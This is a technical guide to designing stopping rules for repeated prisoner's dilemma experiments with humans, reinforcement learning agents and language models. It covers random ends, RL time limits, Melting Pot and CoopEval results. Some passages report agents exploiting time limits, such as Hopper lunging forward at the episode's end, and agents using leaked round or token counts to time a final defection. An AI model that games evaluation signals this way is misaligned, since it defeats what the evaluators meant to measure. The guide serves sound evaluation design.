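*Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) used the survey's estimates to predict first-round cooperation in a game with an equilibrium threshold of 0.5.

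| | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| New players | 45.5% | 56% |
| After 25 matches | 16.1% | 62.7% |

New players hardly distinguish between a game that is almost certain to stop and one that will probably go on. With experience, they mostly learn to stop cooperating where cooperation cannot last. Where it can last, cooperation rises only a little in this example. It doesn't always rise, and Dal Bó found no clear trend at δ = 1/2. Cooperation usually grows with experience when it is risk dominant and not merely an equilibrium.

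Experience has a different effect when the end is known. Embrey and colleagues found that people come to use threshold strategies, in which they cooperate as long as the partner does until some round near the end, then defect. Among pairs that establish cooperation, the first defection comes earlier as they play more matches. People seem to work backward from the last round gradually, over many matches, rather than reasoning it all out before the first. Average cooperation can hide this process, because more pairs may start out cooperating even as defection comes earlier. The evaluator should therefore record the round of the first defection in each match.

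Cooperation may also fall and then recover within a very long match. Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018), in *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, call the evidence for a gradual decline between the same two players unconvincing. They point to a 1960s experiment by Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah in which cooperation eventually recovered when people played hundreds of rounds, so a shorter match could have shown only the decline.

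An agent that cooperates early under a known end may be doing so to keep its partner cooperating for a while, so early cooperation does not show that the agent values cooperation for its own sake. In an experiment by James Andreoni and John Miller, subjects knew the probability that their partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat, and they cooperated more when that probability was higher. This fits the theory that uncertainty about the partner can sustain cooperation in a finite game.

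Reuben and Suetens (2011) developed a more direct test of motives. They observed how the same person behaved with and without future interaction, controlling for what that person expected of the partner. In a prisoner's dilemma with a random end, they found that the most common motive for cooperating was strategic. An evaluator could adapt this test by asking an agent for two choices in the same round, one that counts if the match continues and one that counts if it stops. An agent that cooperates only in the first case is probably cooperating to gain from later rounds.

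### What a hidden end leaves uncontrolled

Dal Bó points out that when the end is hidden, the experimenter cannot control what the players believe about the ending, and the players don't know one another's beliefs. If an agent defects in round 12 of a 20-round match whose length is hidden, it may have believed that round 12 was the last, thought its partner believed so, or had a reason unrelated to the ending.

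Older market experiments show how hard such results are to interpret. In 1963, Lawrence Fouraker and Sidney Siegel found some cooperation when two firms chose how much to produce, but none when three did. In a 1994 study of price competition, Jamie Brown-Kruse and colleagues found prices above the competitive level but far below what a monopolist would charge. Prices were lower in treatments where collusion should have been easier. The theory may have failed, or the subjects may have expected too few rounds for collusion to be worthwhile.

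Hiding the end does not reliably change how much people cooperate either. Normann and Wallace found no significant difference in average cooperation between known, random and hidden ends. A hidden end makes most sense when the real situation also ends without warning and the evaluator wants to see how agents act on their own guesses about when it will end. In that case it helps to collect the guesses, as Murnighan and Roth did. Asking during a match may draw attention to the ending, so it is safer to ask afterwards or to ask agents that are not playing.

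### Four ways to imitate an endless game

Because δ also sets the expected length of a randomly stopped match, an experimenter who wants to see long matches at a moderate δ, or short ones at a high δ, needs another method. Fréchette and Yuksel compared four, all with δ = 0.75:

- With standard random stopping, the match has a 75 percent chance of continuing after each round.
- With stopping in blocks, subjects play four rounds before they learn whether the match has ended. If it ended in round 2, the choices in rounds 3 and 4 don't count. If it has not ended, they play another block.
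- With guaranteed discounted rounds and then random stopping, the first four rounds are certain, but payoffs shrink by a quarter from each round to the next. After round 4 they stop shrinking, and each further round follows with probability 0.75.
- With guaranteed discounted rounds and then a coordination game, subjects play the same first four rounds and make one final choice between grim trigger and always defect. The payoffs for that choice equal what the two strategies would have earned in the rest of an endless game.

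For risk-neutral players, the first three methods give the same incentives. The fourth gives those incentives only if grim trigger and always defect adequately summarize how the match might have continued. The table gives cooperation rates in percent. Mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium in the first twelve matches but not, given the payoffs, in the last six.

| Method | Rounds played | Round 1, cooperation possible in equilibrium | All rounds, same matches | Round 1, cooperation not possible in equilibrium |
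|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random stopping | 4 on average | 75 | 65 | 20 |
| Stopping in blocks | About 6 on average, of which 4 count | 61 | 41 | 18 |
| Guaranteed rounds, then random stopping | 7 on average | 53 | 47 | 25 |
| Guaranteed rounds, then coordination game | 5 | 68 | 57, leaving out the final choice | 18 |

Cooperation dropped sharply under all four methods when the payoffs ruled out mutual cooperation. An experimenter who looked only at that comparison would have thought they all worked. The methods differed in how people sustained cooperation.

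Experienced subjects didn't use the coordination game to reward or punish earlier play, though in theory they could have, as in Benoit and Krishna's finite games. Under the three methods with random stopping, a subject who had cooperated in round 1 was 62 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 5 if the partner had also cooperated in round 1. In the coordination game the difference was 3 points. Most subjects chose its cooperative option whatever had happened before, so a defection in the first four rounds carried little penalty. Cooperation fell quickly over those rounds, as it does in a finite game.

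Communication can fix this. Fréchette and Yuksel describe experiments by David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn in which players who could write freely to each other said how they would respond to a defection, and cooperation became possible. Players limited to a set of messages that did not allow such threats failed to sustain cooperation.

Guaranteed rounds followed by random stopping kept the link between past and future behaviour, but changed the strategies people used. Fréchette and Yuksel estimated that 46 percent of subjects under this method used strategies that open with defection, compared with 18 percent under standard random stopping. The share using grim trigger fell from 32 to 10 percent, while 18 percent used suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the partner. Longer matches made people more cautious at the start, even though the incentives were the same. Each method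 had only three sessions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

This method had advantages too, since cooperation stayed steadier within a match and subjects' earlier experiences affected them less. But the discounting is essential, because if the guaranteed rounds pay full value, players have more to lose from a defection in the opening rounds than from a later one, and the incentives change during the match. Robert Feinberg and Thomas Husted used such a design to study collusion between two firms and found more collusion in the guaranteed rounds than after random stopping began.

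Stopping in blocks produced strategies closer to those under standard random stopping. In early matches, cooperation rose slightly when a new block began, but this restart effect had disappeared by the twelfth match. Blocks are therefore better suited to experiments with many matches. Fréchette and Yuksel recommend standard random stopping unless the research question gives a reason to use another method.

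### People who guess the last round

In theory, when δ is constant, players who are both cooperating have no more reason to defect late in a match than early, but people don't always behave this way.

In *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2017), subjects played 60 matches at δ = 0.95. For part of the experiment, they wrote "if this, then that" rules that determined their moves. Cooperation fell between the first and last rounds of a match. Many subjects' strategies mostly resembled tit-for-tat or grim trigger but also included a rule to defect after several rounds of mutual cooperation. Such rules rarely took effect, so the usual methods of inferring strategies from moves could miss them.

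When two people play, a late defection is hard to interpret because the defector may have feared that the partner was about to defect. Duffy and colleagues removed this possibility by having people play against a computer that used grim trigger. Subjects knew its strategy, passed a quiz on it, and could see the computer's move for each round before choosing their own. The best plan was to cooperate in every round when δ was above 0.5 and defect in every round when it was below.

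The first two groups were 100 students and 149 online workers, who each played 24 matches. Only two students and one online worker followed the best plan throughout. Many of the others cooperated for a while, then defected for the rest of the match. Duffy and colleagues call this end-timing, because these subjects seem to have been trying to defect in the last round. End-timing became more common with practice. Between the first and second halves of the experiment, it rose from 10 to 14 percent of matches among students and from 8 to 12 percent among online workers.

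A third group of 101 students played with values of δ up to 0.85, at which the expected length is about 6.7 rounds. Players earned 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting against a cooperator and 30 for mutual defection.

| Actual length | What the student did | Points earned | Points from steady cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 rounds | Cooperated for 5, then defected | 495 | 450 |
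| 10 rounds | Cooperated for 6, then defected | 660 | 750 |
| 15 rounds | Cooperated for 5, then defected | 765 | 1,125 |

The student defected close to the expected length each time. This suggests the gambler's fallacy, here the belief that an ending becomes more likely the longer the game goes on. The student's guess happened to be right in the first match, which may also have encouraged more guessing.

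Some subjects who seemed to be timing their defection to the end were probably just making mistakes. In each of the three groups, at least two-fifths of subjects returned to cooperation after defecting, which could only lose them points against this computer. But mistakes probably don't explain all of it, because in the first two groups the decline in cooperation over later rounds was clearest among subjects who scored well on a test of reflective thinking.

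A random end therefore reduces endgame effects but does not always remove them. If cooperation falls around the expected length, this does not prove that a norm has broken down, because the agents may be guessing when the game will end. Running the same agents against a partner known to play grim trigger can help show whether they are.

### When chance draws unusual lengths

Two groups with the same δ can have very different experiences if one happens to draw several long matches and the other several short ones. Mengel and colleagues used the data from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey to test whether this luck affects later behaviour. They counted a session as having a long start if more than two-thirds of the matches in its first third reached the median length that theory predicts.

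Subjects had been told the odds that a match would continue, but they also learned from how long their matches lasted. In sessions where the early matches ran long, about 46 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round of later matches, compared with 32 percent in the other sessions. The difference was still 10 percentage points after Mengel and colleagues controlled for δ and the payoffs. The lengths of early matches mattered at least as much as those of recent ones, and the effect was still present in sessions with 72 matches or more.

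This luck can change the result of a comparison between endings. Maria Bigoni and colleagues found more cooperation with a known end than with a random one, the opposite of Dal Bó's result. Their subjects played in continuous time, in matches that lasted 20 seconds when the end was known and had an expected length of 20 seconds when it was random. In the random-end sessions, 81 percent of the early matches were shorter than the theoretical median. Mengel and colleagues repeated the experiment with different sets of match lengths.

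| Ending | Average cooperation |
|---|---|
| Known end | 54% |
| Random end, original lengths | 40% |
| Random end, with long matches in place of short ones and the reverse | 51% |
| Random end, lengths drawn separately for each match | 47% |

Only the original lengths produced a statistically significant difference from the known end. With separate draws, the gap was less than half as large.

Experimenters often try to deal with this by using the same sequence of lengths in every condition. That works if long and short matches affect all conditions equally, but they may not. In a public goods experiment by Volodymyr Lugovskyy and colleagues, subjects decided how much to contribute to a common fund under known and random ends. In the sessions that began with short matches, all four comparisons showed more cooperation under the known end. In those that began with long matches, three of the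 four showed more cooperation under the random end, though not all of these differences were statistically significant.

An evaluator can reduce the influence of early match lengths on later play by using many sequences of lengths and drawing them separately for each pair of agents instead of once for a whole session. Reporting results separately for runs that began with long matches and runs that began with short ones also helps. If the agents keep nothing from one match to the next, earlier lengths cannot influence them, but the evaluator learns nothing about how experience from earlier matches changes their play.

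### Matching the ending to the research question

The table gives a suitable ending for each of several common questions, together with the precaution that matters most.

| Research question | Ending | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents sustain cooperation when more play is always possible? | Standard random stopping | Use many sequences of match lengths |
| Do agents respond to the future or only to the number of rounds? | Random and known ends of equal expected length | Give agents several matches to learn, and compare results round by round |
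| Do agents learn to reason backward from a deadline? | Known end | Record the round of the first defection in every match |
| How do agents behave in long matches when δ is moderate? | Guaranteed discounted rounds, then random stopping | Expect more caution in the first round |
| How can an evaluator observe more rounds while staying close to standard random stopping? | Random stopping in blocks | Run enough matches for the restart effect to fade |
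| How do agents use communication in matches of fixed length? | Guaranteed discounted rounds, then a coordination game | Let agents write freely, and check that the final choice depends on earlier play |
| What do agents do when nobody tells them about the ending? | Hidden end | Find out what ending they expected |
| Do agents try to guess the last round? | Random end against a known grim-trigger partner | Check that agents understand the partner's strategy |

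## Building the stopping rule into the software and the instructions

After choosing a stopping rule, an evaluator has to write the code that ends the match and the instructions that tell the agents about the rule. If the rule in the instructions differs from the one in the code, the agents play a different game from the one the evaluator analyses.

### A stopping rule that existed only on paper

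Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first release said that each match's length was drawn from 7 to 15 rounds, but every match ran for 15 and the prompts didn't mention the length. Seven language models played the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, exchanging messages before each decision. They cooperated about 70 percent of the time, which the release reported as a departure from equilibrium. It used the prediction for a game with a known limit on rounds, which is constant defection. The models had played a game whose end was hidden from them, so that prediction didn't apply.

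Some of the recorded moves were wrong too. The software limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. One model, Kimi K2, often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as defection. In the prisoner's dilemma, 78 percent of Kimi K2's answers were empty. The first release had described the model's defections as strategically timed. In other experiments, the same fault could look like an endgame effect. If a model reasons for longer as the history grows, it will run out of tokens more often late in the match.

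Pechon-Elkins and Chun could correct these errors because they had kept the transcripts of all 1,855 games.

### The procedure in order

1. **Fix δ.** Choose it by comparing it with the thresholds that the payoffs imply. Store it as a single setting that both the stopping code and the instructions use, so that nobody can change one without the other.

2. **Draw the match lengths before any agent plays.** For each match, take a random number U between 0 and 1, divide ln U by ln δ, drop the decimals and add 1. With δ = 0.8 and U = 0.35, the division gives 4.7, so the match lasts five rounds. Record the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that others can reproduce the draws.

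3. **Use the same lengths in every condition.** Give each pair of agents its own sequence of lengths, so that no single run of short matches dominates the results, and reuse the whole set in each condition. If the conditions differ in δ, reuse the values of U instead. The draw that gives five rounds at δ = 0.8 gives ten at δ = 0.9, so a match that is long in one condition is also long in the other.

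4. **Decide on guaranteed rounds and a cap.** With five guaranteed rounds and δ = 0.8 after each round from the fifth on, the mean length is nine rounds instead of five. The cap is the most rounds that the software will run. Since the lengths already exist, the evaluator can set the cap above the longest one, and it will never stop a match. Discarding long draws would be a mistake, because another round would become less likely as the match approached the limit.

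5. **Write the instructions.** Tell the agents the chance of another round, that it stays the same after every round, and that all players have received the same text.

6. **Log what the agents saw.** Save the full prompt for every round, the raw answer, the move that the software took from it, and whether the answer was valid. Also record why each match stopped, since a crash and a planned end can look the same in a table of results.

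Step 2 can easily be off by one round, because some random-number functions count only the rounds before the last and others include it. The average of 10,000 draws at δ = 0.8 should be very close to 5. If it is close to 4, the code is leaving out the last round.

The instructions also have to match how the code works. Under the rules in *Repeated prisoner's dilemma*, which were written for human players, someone throws a die after each round and a six stops the game, so δ is 5/6. An evaluator who has drawn the lengths in advance shouldn't describe a throw after each round, but can truthfully write that a computer chose the length so that, after every round, there is an 80 percent chance of another. Leaving out the average length is probably better, because agents may treat it as a target. Some of Duffy and colleagues' subjects defected close to the expected last round.

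### Endings that depend on what agents do

Drawing the lengths in advance also prevents the agents' choices from affecting the ending. The documentation for the software library imitation, which implements algorithms that learn from demonstrations or human feedback, includes a warning about episodes that end on success or failure, because such endings reveal information about the reward. In CartPole, for example, an agent balances a pole, and the episode ends when the pole falls. An algorithm meant to infer the reward can solve this task by learning only whether the reward is positive or negative.

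The library's developers recommend fixed lengths for evaluating such algorithms. A random length that does not depend on the agents' behaviour also avoids this leak. A rule that stops the match after an invalid answer does not, because an agent whose partner keeps exploiting it could end the match by giving an invalid answer.

Errors can also distort scores. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition between language-model agents at NeurIPS 2025. In one game, Secret Mafia, errors were so common that the rankings could reflect how well agents survived their opponents' failures as much as how well they played. The three-player prisoner's dilemma gave clearer results.

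### How much random lengths vary

A match lasts exactly n rounds with probability δⁿ⁻¹(1−δ), because it has to continue n−1 times and then stop. The standard deviation of match length is √δ/(1−δ), which is almost as large as the mean at the values of δ that evaluators are likely to use.

| δ | Mean length | Standard deviation | Median | Matches with one round | Matches that reach round 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
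| 0.8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 20% | 0.15% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.5 | 7 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 19.5 | 14 | 5% | 22.6% |

At δ = 0.8, one match in five ends before either player can respond to the other's move. Those matches provide evidence about opening moves but not about reward or punishment.

Few matches reach late rounds, so observing those rounds takes many matches. An evaluator who wants 30 matches to reach round 30 should plan for about 640 matches at δ = 0.9, or 6,400 rounds in total. At δ = 0.8, the same goal would take more than 19,000 matches. With only 20 matches at δ = 0.9, there is a 38 percent chance that none reaches round 30.

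Small batches of matches can also differ in average length by chance. If an evaluator draws separate lengths for two conditions, with 20 matches each at δ = 0.8, one condition could easily average four rounds and the other six. It takes about 310 matches for the average to have a 95 percent chance of falling within half a round of the expected five. Using the same lengths in both conditions removes this difference, however few matches there are.

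Extra rounds are a poor substitute for extra matches. When two agents cooperate for 40 rounds, their choices depend on one another, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of independent matches, or of independent groups if agents carry experience from one match to the next. Averaging over all rounds also gives long matches more weight. At δ = 0.8, matches of ten rounds or more make up 13 percent of matches but contain 38 percent of the rounds. Reporting first-round cooperation separately avoids this uneven weighting, because every match has exactly one first round.

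Language models may also have to process a lot of repeated text. If the software resends the whole history in each round, a match of N rounds resends N(N−1)/2 records of earlier rounds, or 45 for a fixed match of ten rounds. For a random end with the same mean, the average is δ/(1−δ)², or 90, because a few very long matches raise it. Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the expected number of rounds but makes the repeated history 4.5 times as long.

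The 7,556 prisoner's dilemma games in the *MINDGAMES* dataset averaged ten turns and about 8,700 tokens. At that rate, 640 matches would use about 5.6 million tokens.

### How the end leaks out

Agents can learn about the ending from details that nobody meant as information.

A **round counter** that reads "round 12 of 20" tells the agent how long the match is. If the match ends at random with a constant δ, "round 12" alone gives no information about when it will end. With a hidden end, the number helps the agent guess, and a model might well expect the match to stop at round 10, 15 or 20. In their first release, Pechon-Elkins and Chun reported spikes of defection near the end of otherwise cooperative matches, although the prompts showed only the current round number. Guessing is one possible explanation. Removing the counter does little if the prompt lists every earlier round, because the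 agent can count them.

A **simulated date** can have the same effect. If each round represents a month and the story begins in January, an agent may expect the match to end in December. The evaluator can choose starting dates at random and leave contracts, seasons and financial years out of the story unless they are part of the test.

A **token or context budget** can reveal the maximum length of a match. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. If an agent sees that 30,000 tokens remain and that each round uses 1,000, it knows that at most 30 more rounds are possible. In theory, a known maximum is enough to unravel cooperation. The budget should comfortably cover the longest match, and the prompt should not show how much remains.

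Agents may know the length of a game in a **familiar benchmark format** before play begins. The prisoner's dilemma games in *MINDGAMES* averaged 10.0 turns in both stages of the competition. Teams developed their agents during the open first stage, so they could have prepared them for that length in the second. The organisers have also published the games, and later models may have seen them in training. Changing the names and the story makes the format harder to recognise, but changing the distribution of lengths protects better because what agents learned about the ending is then wrong.

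Reusing the same sequence of match lengths across conditions can also let agents predict when a match will end, if they remember earlier conditions. An agent that has already played matches of 3, 11 and 1 rounds could recognise the sequence when it starts again. The evaluator should use fresh agents or clear their memory between conditions.

An evaluator can check for leaks by comparing a prompt from the last round of a match with one from the middle. Nothing in the last prompt, apart from the history of play, should hint that the match is about to stop.

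### Terminal states and time limits in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, how the software labels an ending can change what the agent learns. Many algorithms estimate the value of each situation, which is the future reward the agent can expect from it. After an action, the algorithm moves its estimate towards a learning target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimated value of the next situation. Using one estimate to update another in this way is called bootstrapping.

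Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished two reasons why an episode, a stretch of play between resets, might stop. It may reach a terminal state, after which no more reward is possible. Or the experimenter may stop it at a time limit although the task could have continued. With r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and v for the value of the next situation, the targets are:

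- r at a terminal state
- r + γv at a time limit

Suppose two agents cooperate steadily for 3 points a round, γ is 0.9, and the algorithm has correctly estimated the value of continuing as 30. When the software stops the match, the target is 3 if it treats the stop as a real end, and 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 if it treats the stop as a time limit.

This difference can change which action looks better. Against a grim-trigger partner, defecting in the last round earns 5 points and leads to mutual defection afterwards, which has a value of 10. If the game truly ends there, defecting is worth 5 and cooperating is worth 3. If future rounds still count, defecting is worth 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and cooperating is worth 30.

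#### What Pardo and colleagues found

Pardo and colleagues built a small task that resembles a match with a known end. An agent can wait and earn nothing, or jump into a trap, gaining 1 point at once and then losing 1 point in every later step. The best plan is to jump just before time runs out, which an agent can learn to do if it can see the remaining time. Without that information, it does best by never jumping.

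Pardo and colleagues saw something similar in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When the robot could see the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward at the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. For tasks without a natural end, they instead counted the reward the agent could expect after each time limit. A Hopper agent trained this way in episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) later confirmed that this method helps on other simulated robots, especially those that often reached the time limit.

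How the software should treat a stop therefore depends on the game the evaluator wants the agents to learn. If a match has a known last round, the software should treat the stop as terminal and let the agents see how many rounds remain. If the limit only divides an ongoing game into pieces, the software should still count rewards expected after it.

An agent may still be able to learn a fixed match length when the round number is left out. Pardo and colleagues point out that if the limit never varies, an agent can work out when the end is coming by measuring the time since the start. An agent with memory could therefore learn to defect in round 20 of every 20-round match.

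#### How to label a random end

*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface between learning agents and their environments, with separate signals for reaching a terminal state ("termination") and reaching a time limit ("truncation").

A random end that belongs to the game should count as termination. At δ = 0.9 with no other discount, steady cooperation with a payoff of 3 per round has a value of 30. The learning target is 3 + 30 = 33 when the match continues, which happens nine times in ten, and 3 when it stops. These targets average 30, so the algorithm can learn the effect of δ from experience. If the code labels the random stop as truncation, the algorithm adds the value of rounds that will not be played, and δ no longer affects the value it learns. A cap that exists only to limit computation should count as truncation.

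The probability that the game continues, δ, multiplies with the agent's discount factor, γ. If δ = 0.6 and γ = 0.9, the agent values the next round at 0.54 of the current one. With the usual payoffs, an evaluator might think the game is at the risk-dominance threshold of 0.6 when the agents are learning below it. The evaluator should set γ to 1 so that δ is the only discount.

### How Melting Pot ends its episodes

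Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments from DeepMind, includes versions of the prisoner's dilemma and other simple games in which agents move around a map. They collect objects that represent cooperation or defection, then fire a beam at another agent to start an interaction. The mix of objects each agent holds determines the payoffs.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced the original collection, in which these episodes lasted a fixed 1,000 steps. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a random end for all of these games except one, which stops after a single interaction. In the games with a random end, an episode runs for at least 1,000 steps and then has a 10 percent chance of ending after each further 100 steps, so the average length is about 2,000 steps. Trained agents in the two-player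 repeated games usually interact more than 50 times per episode.

A version by other developers, meltingpot-pz's *The Matrix*, uses the same random ending rule but also truncates the repeated prisoner's dilemma at 5,000 steps. Between 1 and 2 percent of episodes would reach that cap.

Because Melting Pot measures length in steps, the chance of another interaction depends on how quickly the agents interact. Once random stopping has begun, this chance is about 0.96 if they interact every 40 steps and 0.9 if they interact every 100. Less-trained agents take longer to interact, so they have fewer interactions in total and a lower chance of another one. An evaluator who compares agents at different stages of training should report the number of interactions as well as steps.

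The training discount matters even more here than the random end. Agapiou and colleagues trained their baseline agents with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, which reduces the weight of the next interaction's payoff to about 0.67 if it comes 40 steps later and about 0.55 if it comes 60 steps later. The payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are again 5, 3, 1 and 0, so cooperation is risk dominant when this weight is at least 0.6. That threshold is only a rough guide in Melting Pot, because agents can hold a mix of objects. But agents that go a long time between interactions may be too impatient to learn cooperation, even though another interaction is very likely.

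## Checking whether language models respond to the ending

A stopping rule can only shape behaviour if the agents take it into account. A language model might weigh the chance of another round against the gain from defecting, as the theory assumes. Or it might habitually cooperate or defect in any game resembling a prisoner's dilemma, regardless of the ending described in the prompt. Both kinds of model can produce the same log at a single value of δ, so researchers have to vary the ending to tell them apart. The results so far include good examples of both.

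### Two models and three chances of stopping

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments between language models and classic strategies such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Their main tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies, a Google model and an OpenAI model. Each pair of players played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Over five phases, strategies with high average scores gained copies and those with low scores lost them. Before each move, the prompt gave the model the payoffs, the chance that the match would stop after each round and the history of play. The model wrote a short reason and then chose its move.

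The table shows how often the more advanced pair of models cooperated.

| Chance of stopping | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Steady cooperation can be an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.5, so only the last tournament was below the threshold. In that tournament, Gemini almost stopped cooperating and ended with 16 of the 24 places, while GPT-4o mini had died out by the third phase. The two models had looked almost the same at δ = 0.9.

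Shorter matches can explain why GPT-4o mini's cooperation rate rose from 87 to 96 percent, so the rise doesn't show that the model became more trusting. In long matches it meets defectors and retaliates, which lowers its rate. With a 75 percent chance of stopping, most matches end before it can retaliate. It retaliated only five times in that tournament and never defected first. Match length can't explain Gemini's fall to 2 percent in the same way, because a rate that low means it was defecting in opening rounds too.

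The written reasons also differed. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 reasons by whether each mentioned the length of the match or the chance of stopping. The table pools each company's models and counts only the reasons on which the two classifiers agreed.

| Chance of stopping | Google's reasons that mentioned the ending | OpenAI's reasons that mentioned the ending |
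|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 58% |
| 25% | 55% | 43% |
| 75% | 99% | 30% (3 of 10) |

At a 25 percent chance of stopping, Google's models cooperated in 63 percent of the decisions whose reasons mentioned the ending and 82 percent of the others. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 82 and 78 percent. Mentioning the ending was associated with less cooperation for Google's models and slightly more for OpenAI's. The exact levels are doubtful because the paper also gives an overall figure of about 95 percent for Google's models, which is hard to reconcile with this breakdown.

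In one written reason from the 75 percent tournament, Gemini gave the match's expected length as four rounds, and it cooperated. The correct figure is 1.33. Four would be right for a 25 percent chance of stopping, so the model had probably confused stopping with continuing. Payne and Alloui-Cros take mistakes like this as evidence that the written reasoning shapes the move. One case can't establish that, but it shows that cooperation at a low δ may come from bad arithmetic rather than habit. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, stated the 75 percent chance correctly in one of its reasons and still cooperated, with the stated aim of building trust if the game went on.

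Both were small models even in 2025, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once. The mix of opponents changed during each tournament, so its thousands of moves are not independent observations. GPT-4o mini made fewer than 200 decisions at the 75 percent chance. No tournament had δ between 0.25 and 0.75. Gemini may have been comparing δ with the payoffs or simply recognising a game that was almost a single play.

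### From a single play to repeated ones

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested newer models in more games. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model, and told each to maximise its own points. The four games were:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with the other, who decides whether to share the returns
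- a traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5 and the one with the lower price gains at the other's expense
- a public goods game, in which three players decide whether to contribute to a common fund.

The actions had neutral labels in the prompts. Each model output a probability for every action, and the software sampled the move from those probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of models three times and collected more than 50,000 decisions.

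When a game was played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o cooperated often, doing so about half the time in most games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around each game. Under repetition, the same players met again with δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, players changed partners at random after every round but saw their new partner's recent moves. In a second version, they also saw the moves of that partner's earlier partners. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The averages are from *CoopEval*, and the rows for single games are its raw payoffs converted to the same scale.

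| Game | Single play | Repetition | Reputation | Reputation with more history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.07** | **0.59** | **0.32** | **0.23** |

The rise from 0.07 to 0.59 is good evidence that these models don't follow one fixed habit. With the same payoffs and the same instruction to be selfish, they did much better for one another once they expected to meet again. However, a model could do this by recognising that a game is repeated, without using the stated probability of another round.

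Two other arrangements worked even better. The average was 0.80 when players could agree on payments tied to their actions, and 0.70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they all knew. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under all these arrangements, if δ is high enough in the repeated ones. The differences in the table therefore come from how the models played, not from whether full cooperation could be an equilibrium.

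#### Why changing partners did so much harm

Reputation can sustain cooperation only if a good record brings better treatment. The models instead cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. They defected 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners who had just defected. A player could therefore lose by defecting but had little to gain from a good record.

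In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two versions of Gemini also failed to cooperate fully 50 to 100 percent of the time. Random re-matching then spreads defection, because the next partner sees it and may defect too. When the same two models play each other repeatedly, a cooperative pair can keep cooperating whatever GPT-4o does in its own matches.

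An evaluator who changes partners between rounds should therefore not expect results from fixed pairs to hold, even with the same δ in the prompt. Showing agents more history may not help either. In *CoopEval*, the version with more information did worse in all four games.

#### What simulated selection adds

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually moving to the models that scored best. They started with equal shares of the six models and used the recorded payoffs to increase the shares of the more successful ones over 1,000 steps. The average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99 under repetition, but fell from 0.07 to 0.02 in single plays as GPT-4o's occasional cooperation disappeared.

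No model learned anything in this simulation, and no new games took place. The mix shifted towards models that had done well together, so the result depends on which six models it started with. The mix mattered a lot in the public goods game, where the payoff under repetition rose from 0.33 to 0.99 once the models that spoiled cooperation in groups of three had lost their share of the mix. The method didn't work for reputation, where a score depends on a changing series of partners, so the study leaves open whether selection would improve cooperation there.

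### Why a flat response to δ proves little

The clearest evidence for habit in *CoopEval* is a smaller test that varied δ in the prisoner's dilemma. Players get 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. The second column shows how likely a partner must be to play grim trigger for cooperating to be worthwhile.

| δ | Lowest sufficient probability | Average payoff under repetition | Average payoff under reputation |
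|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 43% | 1.86 | 1.54 |
| 0.8 | 25% | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 1.84 | 1.32 |

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that play under repetition is insensitive to δ, and add that Pal and colleagues found the same. But the three values tested, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, are all above the points at which cooperation in this game can be an equilibrium (0.5) and becomes risk dominant (0.67). A model that thought its partner at least 43 percent likely to cooperate would have the same best opening move at all three. The payoffs were also already close to the maximum of 2, so they had little room to rise. Habitual cooperators would produce this flat response, but so would models that calculate carefully and trust their partners, and only a test with δ below 0.5 could distinguish the two.

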